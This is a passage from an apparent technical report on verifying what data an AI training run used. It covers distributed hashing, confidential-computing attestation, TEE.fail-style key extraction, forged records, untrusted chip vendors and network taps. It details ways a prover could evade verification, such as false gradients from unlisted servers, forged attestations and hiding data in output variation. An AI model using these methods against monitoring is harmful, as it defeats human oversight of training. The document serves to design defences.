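MSH(D) = MSH(D₁) × MSH(D₂) × … × MSH(Dₘ) mod q

Here D₁ to Dₘ are the shares that the m servers read. In the earlier example, records A, B and C have the hashes 7, 12 and 5, and the prime is 101. One server reads A and B and reports 7 × 12 = 84. Another reads C and reports 5. The product is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101, and 16 is the hash of the full corpus.

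If both servers read B, the second reports 60 instead of 5, and the product leaves a remainder of 91. The verifier can tell that something is wrong but not which server caused it. Publishing a reference value for each share would identify the server, as long as the coordinator assigns the shares in advance.

The servers also have to agree on how to number the records. Each record's hash includes its position in the corpus, so the second server has to hash C as record 3, even though C is the first record in its own share. Training software also often pads the shares by repeating a few records so that every server has the same number. If the second server reads A as well as C, the combined remainder is 11. A verifier who knows about the repetition and has A's hash can predict this, since 16 × 7 = 112 also leaves a remainder of 11.

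Multiplying the hashes takes very little work. With a 2,048-bit prime, the hashes from 1,250 servers occupy 320 kilobytes.

The weights need a different method. In data parallelism, all the servers' copies of the model should have the same hash. Larger models are split up, with each server holding one part. The verifier can hash the parts' hashes in a fixed order:

h(W) = H(h(W₁) ∘ h(W₂) ∘ … ∘ h(Wₘ))

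A multiset hash of the parts alone would be unsuitable, because swapping two layers would produce a different model with the same hash.

When a model is split by layers, many servers never read the corpus and instead receive intermediate results from the servers that hold the earlier layers. Servers that don't read the corpus have no data record, so the evidence that they trained on the recorded data comes entirely from the protected connections and the membership list.

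### Failed and replaced servers

If each server fails once every two years on average, a cluster of 1,250 would have a failure about every 14 hours, or roughly 154 in a 90-day run. The protocol has to handle these failures without leaving a gap in the evidence.

When a server fails, the coordinator removes it from the list and issues a new list with a higher number. The remaining members agree on new keys, in case the failed server comes back and still has the old ones. A replacement attests like any new member. All the servers then load the last checkpoint and confirm its hash before they continue.

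They also have to restore their running data hashes. In the example, suppose the second server crashes after the first has read A and B. Training restarts from a checkpoint made before either server read anything, so the servers read all three records again. If the first server keeps its old value of 84, it reports 84 × 84, and the final product leaves a remainder of 31 instead of 16. The first reading had no effect on the finished model, because the servers discarded the resulting updates. Each checkpoint should therefore include the running hashes as well as the weights.

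If the coordinator fails, the prover might restart it with an old membership list that includes a server that has since been removed. Members can prevent this by rejecting any list with a lower number than the last one they accepted. If all the members restart at once, they need a copy of the latest number somewhere the prover cannot change it, such as a public log.

An ordinary server that restarts with different software loses the keys in its protected memory and has to attest again, but a chip's firmware is harder to monitor between attestations. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. They also suggest challenges at random times with short deadlines, although these may be incompatible with a cluster that has no outside connection.

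### What one unattested server can do

Suppose a third server that is not on any list joins the two in the example. It trains on a forbidden record D, sends its gradient to the others and reports no hash. The attested servers still report 84 and 5, and the product still leaves a remainder of 16. Every signed record is correct, but the model has also learned from D.

If 1,250 attested servers split a corpus of 15 trillion tokens evenly, each reads 12 billion tokens. One additional server working at the same speed could add another 12 billion, more than Choi and colleagues used for their entire GPT-2 run.

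A dishonest server can also send a false gradient. In data parallelism, each update uses the average of all n servers' gradients. If the prover wants that average to be g*, the dishonest server sends n × g* minus the sum of the other gradients. The prover knows the data and the order the servers read it in, so it could calculate the other servers' gradients for one step while they wait. In plain gradient descent, one such step could replace the whole model. All the servers would apply the same false update, so comparing their copies of the weights would not reveal it.

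Baker and colleagues describe this attack in a cluster that mixes compliant and malicious chips. The malicious chips exchange data without logging it, or a malicious CPU sends unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. They give two defenses. Each chip could require the others to show a certificate, signed by the verifier, that they run the required protocol. Or a master CPU could record the identity of every chip in the cluster and include the list in the workload certificate, so that the verifier can see any additions or omissions. The protocol above combines both defenses.

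Both defenses identify the members when they connect. To make sure a connection still leads to the same chip later, Baker and colleagues suggest encryption, occasional challenges, electronic measurements or tamper-evident cameras. Encryption is the strongest option because it authenticates every message, whereas a prover could interfere between challenges. Encryption isn't available on NVLink in Hopper servers, so a verifier would have to use one of the other methods there.

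The master CPU can list only the machines it has a record of. If a member's software also accepts data from an unlisted machine, the list will still look complete. The examiner therefore has to confirm that the measured training program connects only to members.

The verifier could look for unlisted machines from outside by installing devices that copy network traffic. Baker and colleagues estimate that a connection between servers carries 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a device could keep only a sample. Encryption would also hide the contents. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the prover oversees, or using confidential computing only in occasional tests on a small part of the cluster. The second option would remove the protection that the data record depends on. But finding unlisted machines may not require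 the contents, since the devices should be able to detect which machines exchange traffic.

### What remains untested

*PAL*M* proposes that each server in a distributed run return a proof for its share of the data, and that the verifier combine the hashes. The paper claims that the design is scalable, including for distributed computing, but it leaves proofs of distributed training to future work. It names three unsolved problems: how complex verification becomes, what happens if a server is corrupted, and how to achieve Byzantine resilience, the ability to keep working when some servers behave arbitrarily.

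Methods for handling faulty servers in ordinary distributed training may not work for attestation. For example, a cluster can tolerate a few faulty servers by taking the median of the servers' gradients instead of the average, which limits the effect of extreme values. But a gradient from forbidden text can look normal, so the median would not reliably exclude it. A cluster can support the claim that a model saw no other data only if every server is honest.

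For models too large for one GPU's memory, the paper suggests quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Quantization is more useful for running or fine-tuning a finished model than for training a very large one from scratch, which developers usually do by splitting the model among many GPUs. The paper's formal proof also does not include other servers.

The published evidence is strongest at the smallest scale. PAL*M produced a complete data record for training on one GPU. Two companies have trained models on eight protected GPUs in one server, but neither recorded the data. For a rack, the evidence consists of NVIDIA's descriptions of a product that has only recently begun to ship. No public test of protected training across many racks is known. An experiment with two eight-GPU servers could already test much of the protocol, including whether the attested servers refuse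 an unlisted third machine and whether the combined hash stays correct after one of the two fails.

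## Attacks by an operator who holds the hardware

The evidence described so far depends on attestation keys stored inside machines that the prover may own. A prover with its own data center can open any server, attach equipment to it and take as long as it likes.

### Who the hardware is meant to keep out

Chip makers developed confidential computing for cloud customers who want to hide their data from the company that runs the servers. According to *Proof of Cloud*, the memory encryption in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP also counters passive physical attacks, such as analyzing memory chips offline. Both vendors exclude active tampering, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory while the machine is running, from the attacks they aim to stop.

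According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, users have to trust whoever hosts the machine not to carry out invasive attacks on it. This is often reasonable for a cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and little interest in any one customer's files. *PAL*M* makes the same assumption about training, and also excludes an operator who physically swaps the GPUs from its threat model. When a developer trains on its own servers, however, the assumption requires trusting the party under suspicion.

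The primer argues that recent physical attacks confirm the vendors' decision to exclude such attacks from their threat models. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, had written a year earlier that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. This disagreement matters to cloud customers deciding what to buy, but makes little difference to a verifier whose prover owns the machines, because neither Intel nor AMD promises protection in that case.

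### Leaked data and leaked keys

An attack on a trusted execution environment (TEE) may expose the data inside it or the key that signs attestations. Cloud customers worry most about exposure of their data. In a training run on the prover's own servers, the data usually belongs to the prover, who learns nothing by spying on it. But the TEE might also hold a supplier's licensed records, or a test for forbidden data that the verifier wants to keep secret. Even if an attack exposed these, the hashes in the data record would still be correct.

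A leaked attestation key destroys the record's value as evidence, because the prover can forge the record without running the loader. It can copy the loader's published measurements into a statement, add whatever data hashes it likes and sign the result. It can also answer a fresh nonce, claim the latest firmware and include a hash of its own connection key. Of the verifier's checks on the CPU's statement, only the revocation check could expose the forgery, and only after someone had reported the leak.

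The vendor's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a key from one machine can't be used to sign for another. But a prover needs only one compromised server to bring unrecorded data into a cluster, and if it forged the coordinator's attestation, it could admit any machine it wanted.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They report that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that a hobbyist could buy it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

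| Technology | What the researchers achieved | What a prover could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Extracted the machine-specific key that certifies attestation keys | Sign any data record without running the loader |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) | Impersonate the loader on its encrypted connections |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential mode | Presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own | Train on an unprotected GPU |

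The Intel machines were fully updated and had the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's verification software gives. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, adds that one forged quote received this status even though it contained nonsensical measurements. Requiring the latest security version therefore does not protect against such attacks.

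The AMD result is narrower. In their summary, the researchers report extracting attestation keys only from Intel processors, and the keys they describe extracting on AMD belonged to software inside the CVM. The AMD processors were Zen 5 models with ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software, but not a device on the memory connection, from observing a CVM's encrypted memory.

NVIDIA's guarantee failed without any attack on the GPU's own keys. CENSUS found that evidence about a GPU is only as reliable as the program in the CVM that collects it. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's part of the attestation, they could run GPU work without protection and still pass.

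Two related attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from some of the same researchers, extracted a signing key from Intel SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, which also targets DDR4, broke both SGX and AMD's SEV with a module that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

#### How the vendors responded

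Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

AMD does sometimes address physical attacks despite this exclusion. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD considered the flaw outside its threat model but still released updates for it in December 2025. AMD's firmware also now checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup and reports the check in the attestation.

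TEE.fail is harder to fix because it exploits a weakness in the part of the chip that encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change this. SGX on personal computers used a stronger encryption method but protected at most 512 megabytes, whereas the server version supports up to a terabyte.

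In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (September 2026) still called it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. No independent test has established whether the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, resist similar attacks. Research groups are designing chips that would regenerate a signing key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it, but according to the forum post, these chips will probably take years.

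### Attacks that need only software

An operator can also attack a TEE without opening the server, through side channels. A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation, such as its timing, memory use pattern or power consumption, that reveals something about the data. The host's software can observe many of these effects. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to research on such leaks, announces no fix and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret values. The examiner who approves a data loader would therefore have to check how the loader handles its keys. Constant-time code does not protect against TEE.fail, which extracted a key from a program written that way.

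Other software attacks change what a protected program does. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several on SEV-SNP. One, CacheWarp, returns parts of a virtual machine's state to earlier values. In principle, such an attack could undo an update to a loader's running hash, so that a record reached the model without being included in the final hash. AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates for these flaws with higher security version numbers, so a verifier can exclude machines that lack the updates by requiring current versions.

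The BadAML attack exploits the tables that a host uses to describe its hardware to a virtual machine at startup. These tables can contain code that the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to private memory. Intel's virtual firmware can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but the ordinary launch measurement on SEV-SNP does not include them. An attested loader's reference image must either measure the tables or refuse to run code from them.

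Working on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin extracted the permanent secret from which a chip derives all its attestation keys. An operator who controls the server's firmware can do this with software alone. The operator can then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the original flaw, which undermines the version check. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. A verifier would be safer rejecting all Milan processors, however recent the firmware they report. The paper does not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

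### Whether a data record needs secrecy

If the prover is allowed to see its own data, an attested data loader might need only integrity, meaning nobody can change the program or its memory while it runs. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *ExclaveFL* for a federated-learning system, which *PAL*M* calls VerifiableFL. The system's exclaves contain no secrets, so the record remains valid even if the operator reads everything inside them, directly or through a side channel. Training throughput fell by less than 12% compared with unprotected training.

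An ordinary loader keeps a private key for its encrypted connections, and anyone who copies that key can send messages in the loader's name. An exclave has no connection key to steal, because the hardware signs the inputs and outputs of each step instead. Most side channels then give the prover only information it already has.

Even a loader that holds no secrets depends on the secrecy of the key that signs its attestations. On Intel processors, the quoting enclave holds this key in TEE memory, where both TEE.fail and earlier side-channel attacks could reach such keys. AMD's design comes closer to solving this problem, because the Secure Processor holds the signing key and never gives it to other software.

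Even on current AMD hardware, an operator might be able to obtain a genuine signature on false hashes by reading a secret communication key from the CVM's memory. The CVM uses this key to request reports from the Secure Processor. Guo and colleagues propose replacing the key with a page of memory that only the exclave and the Secure Processor can access. Only AMD can make that change to its firmware, so the researchers tested a slightly less secure substitute that uses a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

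Guo and colleagues also assume that the adversary will not physically extract keys from the Secure Processor, because this would take too much money and expertise. A government could probably supply both. Shen and Qin cite an earlier physical attack that exposed attestation secrets on three generations of AMD processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 3. Their own attack on Milan needed no physical access.

Integrity is also harder to guarantee than the argument implies. Chuang and colleagues point out that when TEEs moved from personal computers to servers, their memory encryption lost its protections for integrity and against replaying old data. An exclave relies on the processor to stop other software from writing to its memory, but the processor cannot control a device on the memory connection. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory and evades AMD's startup check. A prover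 who could alter memory this way might change a running hash without learning a key.

The argument therefore holds well against a host that can only run software and spy on the loader, but is much weaker against an owner who can take the server apart.

### Guarding the servers

If the hardware cannot protect itself from its owner, someone else has to watch it. If the prover rents its machines, the cloud company might do this. *Proof of Cloud* combines the CPU's attestation with one from a TPM certified by the cloud company, to show that the work ran in that company's data center. The design treats the data center as a disinterested third party, assuming that the harm to the company's reputation from a physical attack would outweigh any gain.

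A verifier who relies on this needs the cloud company to be independent of the prover. The forum post describes guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers, but these measures keep out strangers and would not stop the company's own management. It also warns that a government can secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate. This would matter in an agreement between rival states, where the prover may be the government of the country hosting the data center.

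#### Certificates of custody

Sakurai proposes a simpler way to show who manages a machine. Every processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation or in the vendor's certificate. The organization in charge of the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the certified identifier matches the one in the attestation. This adds about 5 milliseconds to verification and works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Intel offers a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

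A certificate of this kind stops a prover from buying another server, extracting its key off-site and passing the server off as part of an approved cluster. But the design assumes that the organization signing the certificates is honest and physically protects its machines. A verifier can't rely on a prover's signature for its own servers, so an inspectorate would have to sign instead, and it would need continuing evidence that nobody had tampered with the machines after it signed.

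The forum post describes a related effort in which human witnesses confirm that a specific provider controls specific hardware. They have to check every processor individually, and according to the post, the method does not scale. If each server had two processors, witnesses would have to check 2,500 of them for the 1,250-server cluster in the earlier example.

#### Seals, cameras and inspections

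Occasional inspections would probably miss the theft of a key. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the forum post, or three minutes according to an article that Schneier quotes. The prover could then remove the equipment, leaving the server's firmware unchanged. Shavit's random inspections look for altered chips, but stealing a key may not alter the chip.

A tamper-evident enclosure would preserve evidence of tampering between the verifier's visits. The verifier would have to supply the seals, or at least record features of them that the prover could not copy, and then examine them regularly. The enclosure has to cover the processor, the memory and the connections between them. In a server with H100 GPUs, it should also cover the links between the GPUs, which carry unencrypted data. There appears to be no published trial of such enclosures on AI servers.

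Maintenance is the main practical difficulty. The example cluster would have about 154 server failures in a 90-day run, and repairing a failed server often means opening it. An inspector could attend every repair, but this requires staff on site almost permanently. The coordinator could instead exclude an opened server until an inspector has sealed it again, which reduces the cluster's capacity whenever inspectors are slow to arrive.

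Cameras could reduce the number of visits. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras for watching connections between chips, and the same cameras could watch the server cases. The verifier would need continuous footage that the prover could not edit, and people or software to review it. The prover would have to accept that the footage might reveal how it builds and operates its data center. Cameras also can't record what happened before they were installed, so the prover could extract a key from a new server before moving it into the hall.

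The verifier can partly deal with that earlier period on Intel machines. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so forgeries under the old identity no longer match the current certificate. An inspector could watch the reset, seal the machine and only then sign a certificate for the new identity. The order matters because a prover with access to the unsealed machine could extract the new key too. On an AMD Milan processor, every version of the attestation key comes from the same permanent secret, so a reset would not help if the prover had already obtained that secret. The verifier would need to know who had held the chip since it left the factory, or refuse to accept it.

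### Revoking a leaked key

Revocation works well once a leak is known. The vendor can put the machine's certificate on its revocation list, and in Sakurai's design, the organization that certified the machine can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the vendor. The verifier has to check the current lists every time it examines a record and decide how old a list it will accept.

A dishonest prover has no reason to report that it has extracted a key from its own hardware. The vendor would usually learn of the theft only if the key appeared in public, an employee came forward or an inspector found the equipment. Contradictory statements from the same processor would also be a warning, and the coordinator could look for them, for example by checking whether one server's statements placed it in two runs at once.

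After a key is revoked, the verifier must also decide which older records to accept, since forged signatures look the same as genuine ones. If the prover had entered each record in a public log when it was made, the verifier could keep those logged before the theft. But the date of the theft may be impossible to establish. A cautious verifier would then reject every record from that machine since its last witnessed inspection, which would also leave every later checkpoint in the run without evidence.

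### Re-running a sample elsewhere

A stolen key lets the prover sign false hashes, but it does not alter how data changes the weights during training. The verifier can therefore re-run part of the training, as in proof-of-learning, and reject a record that fails this test, even if its signature is valid.

The check is strongest against large lies. Suppose a prover trains a model on one corpus and forges a record for a completely different one. Every segment of the record is then false, and re-running any one of them should expose it. Smaller lies need a larger sample. In the earlier 90-day run with 720 segments, suppose that 10% are false. Re-running 29 random segments would miss all of the false ones about 5% of the time:

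(1 − 0.1)²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If only one segment is false, the verifier has a 4% chance of finding it with the same sample. Even in a segment that the verifier re-runs, the tolerance for differences between chips could hide a modest amount of extra data.

On the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier accounting example, each three-hour segment takes 30,000 GPU-hours, so 29 segments would take 870,000. If the model fits on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar GPUs, that cluster would need about 36 days for that work. The verifier must choose the segments after the prover has committed to the whole record, and the prover must have kept every checkpoint and batch that the verifier might request.

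Guo and colleagues regard re-running as a poor substitute for runtime evidence because it is expensive and training is not fully repeatable. Re-running also requires a trusted cluster, which the attested loader was supposed to make unnecessary. The forum post suggests having several operators run the same job, so that one honest operator can expose a false result. For a large training run, this would multiply the cost and require the prover to share its data and methods with other companies.

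A sample costs less and involves fewer outsiders. The prover could still object that the trusted cluster might leak its data, and the verifier could object that the prover might tamper with the cluster. Both sides would therefore have to guard it, but with eight GPUs in each server, they would seal and watch 125 servers instead of 1,250. Nobody would need to open servers in the middle of a production run.

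## Trust in the chip vendors

The verifier accepts the hardware's signature on a data record because Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has certified the signing key. An outsider can check the certificate, but has to take the vendor's word for much of what the certificate depends on.

### What the verifier takes on trust

A vendor might abuse its position for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. The technical effect is the same either way, so the table distinguishes only between deliberate abuse and carelessness.

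| What the verifier relies on | What a dishonest or coerced vendor could do | What a careless vendor could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Root keys | Certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist | A thief copies the root key and does the same |
| Device certificates | Keep a copy of a real chip's secret and sign in its name | A leak of factory records exposes many chips at once |
| Firmware and circuits | Add a hidden command that makes the chip sign false measurements | A prover finds a flaw with the same effect |
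| Reference values | List altered firmware as genuine | Verifiers reject honest machines or accept flawed firmware |
| Revocation lists | Leave out a leaked key, or revoke an honest prover's key | Forged records pass until someone updates the list |
| Online verification services | Report a forgery as valid, or refuse to answer | A bug gives wrong results, or an outage stops all checks |

Whoever controls a root key can give a prover a valid certificate for a machine that doesn't exist, and the prover can then sign any data record it likes. A public log of every certificate would make this riskier for the cheater, because a verifier could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips sold.

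Vendors may also be able to impersonate real chips, as CENSUS concluded about Intel. Outsiders cannot rule out that someone at the factory kept a copy of an NVIDIA GPU's identity key.

Firmware is similarly hard to check because most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, since NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

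A verifier can take over some of these tasks, but it still needs the vendors' revocation lists and their reference values for firmware.

A data record also depends on two vendors at once, because a false statement about either the confidential virtual machine (CVM) or the GPU is enough to undermine it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each vendor has a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is

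1 − (1 − 0.02)² ≈ 4%

If a forger had to compromise both vendors, the chance would be 0.02², or 0.04%. Both figures assume that the vendors fail independently, which is wrong if one government can give orders to both.

### A national regulator and a domestic laboratory

Suppose a regulator checks a domestic laboratory that trains on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The vendors would gain little by helping the laboratory deceive the regulator, and they would risk their reputation with all their other customers. If the vendors are in the same country, the regulator's government can also require them to disclose firmware, explain how they protect their root keys and report leaks quickly. In that situation, carelessness by the vendors is a bigger danger than collusion with the laboratory.

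The Trusted Computing Group suggests that vendors undergo a single vetted audit that all their customers can rely on. It also suggests publishing the deployed software and recording it in a public log. The log stops an operator from hiding a malicious version after deploying it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

The regulator also needs a procedure for failed attestations. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. If the regulator treated every failure as cheating, it would punish laboratories for firmware bugs.

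Trust in the vendor is harder to establish if the laboratory designs its own chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists Google and Amazon among the companies with their own AI accelerators. If Google trained a model on its own chips, the prover would also be the vendor and could certify any key it wanted. An Intel processor could still attest to what the data loader read, but the evidence about the training step would come from Google alone.

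A regulator in a country with no major chip makers cannot compel Intel or NVIDIA to open their records, but the vendors' government has little reason to help that country's laboratories cheat. The regulator would probably worry more that the vendors or their government might stop supplying certificates and revocation lists during a dispute.

### Two rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep certain data out of large training runs. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

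When the United States is the prover, China has to rely on statements signed by American chips. The US government could order Intel to certify a false key, and China would see only a valid certificate. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states will trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

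An order to sign a false certificate might involve only a few employees. Altering the chip itself would be harder to hide. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design needs several layers of approval, so many people in the company would normally know about it.

When China is the prover and trains on American chips, the vendors are on the verifier's side. The United States still has to worry that the Chinese operator has extracted a key. China might suspect that the chips contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. A vendor could also revoke the chips' certificates, leaving China unable to prove its compliance. The US government could have a vendor forge a record of a violation in the name of a Chinese-owned machine, and China could not use the signature to disprove it.

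China could train on its own chips instead. Baker and colleagues name Huawei among the designers that have implemented or announced some version of confidential computing for AI chips. This doesn't establish that anyone can attest a complete Huawei server today, and there appears to be no public, independent examination comparable to Gu and colleagues' study of the H100. The loader would also need a processor that supports CVMs. Even if all this worked, other countries would have the same problem with Huawei, because the Chinese government could give it orders.

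Neither state therefore has good reason to rely on the other's chips alone. It might accept them as one source of evidence among several, because a forged record would also have to agree with re-run samples, computing totals and staff accounts. An exposed forgery would damage the vendor's sales abroad as well as the agreement. But Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the whole verification system, then use only the attacks that worked reliably.

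### How secure the chips are likely to be

Even an honest vendor can make a chip that a state can break. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues judge that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips, and in the processors in the same cluster, are unlikely to be robust.

The chip vendors' security record is mixed at best, according to the working paper. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel Trusted Platform Module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies. This count is hard to interpret because researchers find more vulnerabilities in products they examine more closely. Some products have improved. Breaking an iPhone's secure boot was common a decade ago, but publicly known methods now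 work only on phones that have gone years without an update. TEE.fail, which appeared three months after the working paper, supports that paper's more pessimistic reading of the record.

The experts also criticized the industry's security practices. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA said it had no bug bounty program. Companies that have one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, and a government trying to defeat a treaty could pay far more.

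Part of the problem is commercial, because security features can slow a chip down and fixing a flaw can delay its release. One expert said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Vendors would have to weigh the extra security a treaty needs against the speed that most customers are paying for.

A designer or manufacturer in the supply chain can also insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to the circuits that alters what the chip does. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. NVIDIA's accelerators pass through at least two companies, since NVIDIA designs them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

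Vendors can repair some flaws by updating the firmware, but they cannot update circuits or code in read-only memory. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacement with 4 million H100s at $30,000 each:

4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion

At the same price, replacing all 10,000 GPUs in the cluster from the earlier examples would cost $300 million. This figure illustrates the scale and excludes the processors. Owners replace their GPUs every few years anyway, so phasing in secure chips would cost less, but the verifier would have to wait for the new chips.

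Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, verification built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair. But they say existing features may prove secure enough.

### Ways to depend less on the vendor

#### Published designs and scanned chips

If a vendor published the design of the circuits that hold its keys, outsiders could search it for flaws. Open-source designs for such circuits exist, but the leading AI chips don't yet use a thoroughly vetted one. Vendors want to protect their designs, so they might disclose only the security circuits. The verifier would also have to confirm that the published circuits control the chip and are not a decoy.

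A laboratory can compare a chip with its published design by removing the chip's layers one by one and photographing each with an electron microscope. It first checks that the images match the published layout, then reconstructs the circuit from the layout and checks that against the design too. Companies already use these methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies in parallel or scanning only the security circuits.

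Scanning usually destroys the chip, so the verifier can examine only a sample. Scanning 300 GPUs would destroy about $9 million of hardware at the price above. A sample of that size would probably catch the tampering if 1% of all chips were altered, but a prover may need to alter the chips in only one server. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a random sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of including at least one of that server's eight GPUs.

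A chip with altered circuits can pass inspection even when it is scanned. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) studied images of chips from four manufacturing generations and found, in every generation, basic circuit elements that perform different functions but look the same or nearly the same under the microscope. The problem was worst in the generation with the smallest features. Designers can avoid these elements, but that helps only if the verifier trusts the designer. Better imaging might distinguish some of them, at greater cost.

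*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral authorities when companies won't open their processes to a rival.

#### Dedicated security modules

A dedicated security module is a separate part of a chip that handles only tasks such as managing keys. It can be small enough for reviewers to understand fully. Many of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed favored this approach. According to the working paper, NVIDIA's GPUs lack such modules.

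Gu and colleagues' findings complicate that claim. The H100 has a processor built specifically for confidential computing, and only that processor can read the chip's identity key. Besides guarding keys, it decrypts data and helps switch the GPU into confidential mode, and its firmware is closed. Dedicated modules have failed too. One expert said researchers had broken the security of every such module they had been able to examine.

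#### Keys from several parties

Two states could each install a security module with its own key and require both signatures on every data record. They could also require both states' approval for firmware updates, so that a vendor couldn't change the chip's behavior alone.

The two sides should not generate a shared signing key by combining random numbers that each reveals, because both would then know the key and either could forge signatures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses this method to produce random values that neither side can choose.

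A second signature adds little if the second module signs whatever hash the first chip supplies. The second module has to read the data itself, which requires access to the cables or memory that carry it.

Inspectors can also identify chips without the vendor's keys. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) mentions adhesive glitter, whose random pattern an inspector can photograph and compare later. The glitter would help detect a swapped chip but could not sign a data record. The same paper says there are serious open questions about the security of keys stored on chips, including NVIDIA's.

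#### Verification run by the verifier

The easiest step for a verifier is to run its own verification service, because the vendors' signature formats and certificates are public. The verifier then does not have to trust a vendor's service to answer truthfully, and the vendor cannot see which records the verifier is checking. However, the verifier's service cannot detect a false certificate that the vendor signed with its real root key.

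Two states also need reference values that neither has falsified. Baker and colleagues suggest that the states create these together by simulating a correct startup inside confidential-computing hardware. Both states would have to trust the source of that hardware, so this remedy depends on the other remedies.

### Separate devices that watch the network

The rival approach leaves the AI chips untrusted and places separate devices on the cables between them. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's proposal, the taps hash this traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the data. The verifier later picks random samples to be re-run in a guarded facility much like Shavit's trusted cluster.

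Each tap would consist of several simple devices from different supply chains, which compute the same hashes and check one another. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a server with eight $30,000 GPUs, 1% would be $2,400.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, on which Cankaya is also the first author, describes a gateway for all traffic in and out of a data center. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that the gateway sends only hashes. The gateway also overwrites unused fields in each packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, to keep messages from being hidden in those fields or in the timing. Each side checks the other's devices, so they don't need to agree on a chip that both trust.

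Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 billion. According to the paper, existing equipment can do parts of the job at full speed.

A prover could still leak data by hiding it in the slight variation in an AI model's outputs between runs. The paper estimates that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 million bits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Running models so that they give exactly the same output every time would reduce how much could leak.

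For claims about training data, the incoming traffic matters more. The gateway hashes this traffic but does not limit what a prover can hide in it, so forbidden text could arrive disguised as ordinary user requests. The hashes would commit the prover to those requests, but an inspector would still have to recognize what they contained. Like an attested cluster, the system also needs guards to ensure that no other connection exists.

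#### The conflict with encrypted links

The encryption that protects a batch on its way from the CVM to the GPU also prevents a tap from reading it. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them as well, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that data centers increasingly encrypt their networks.

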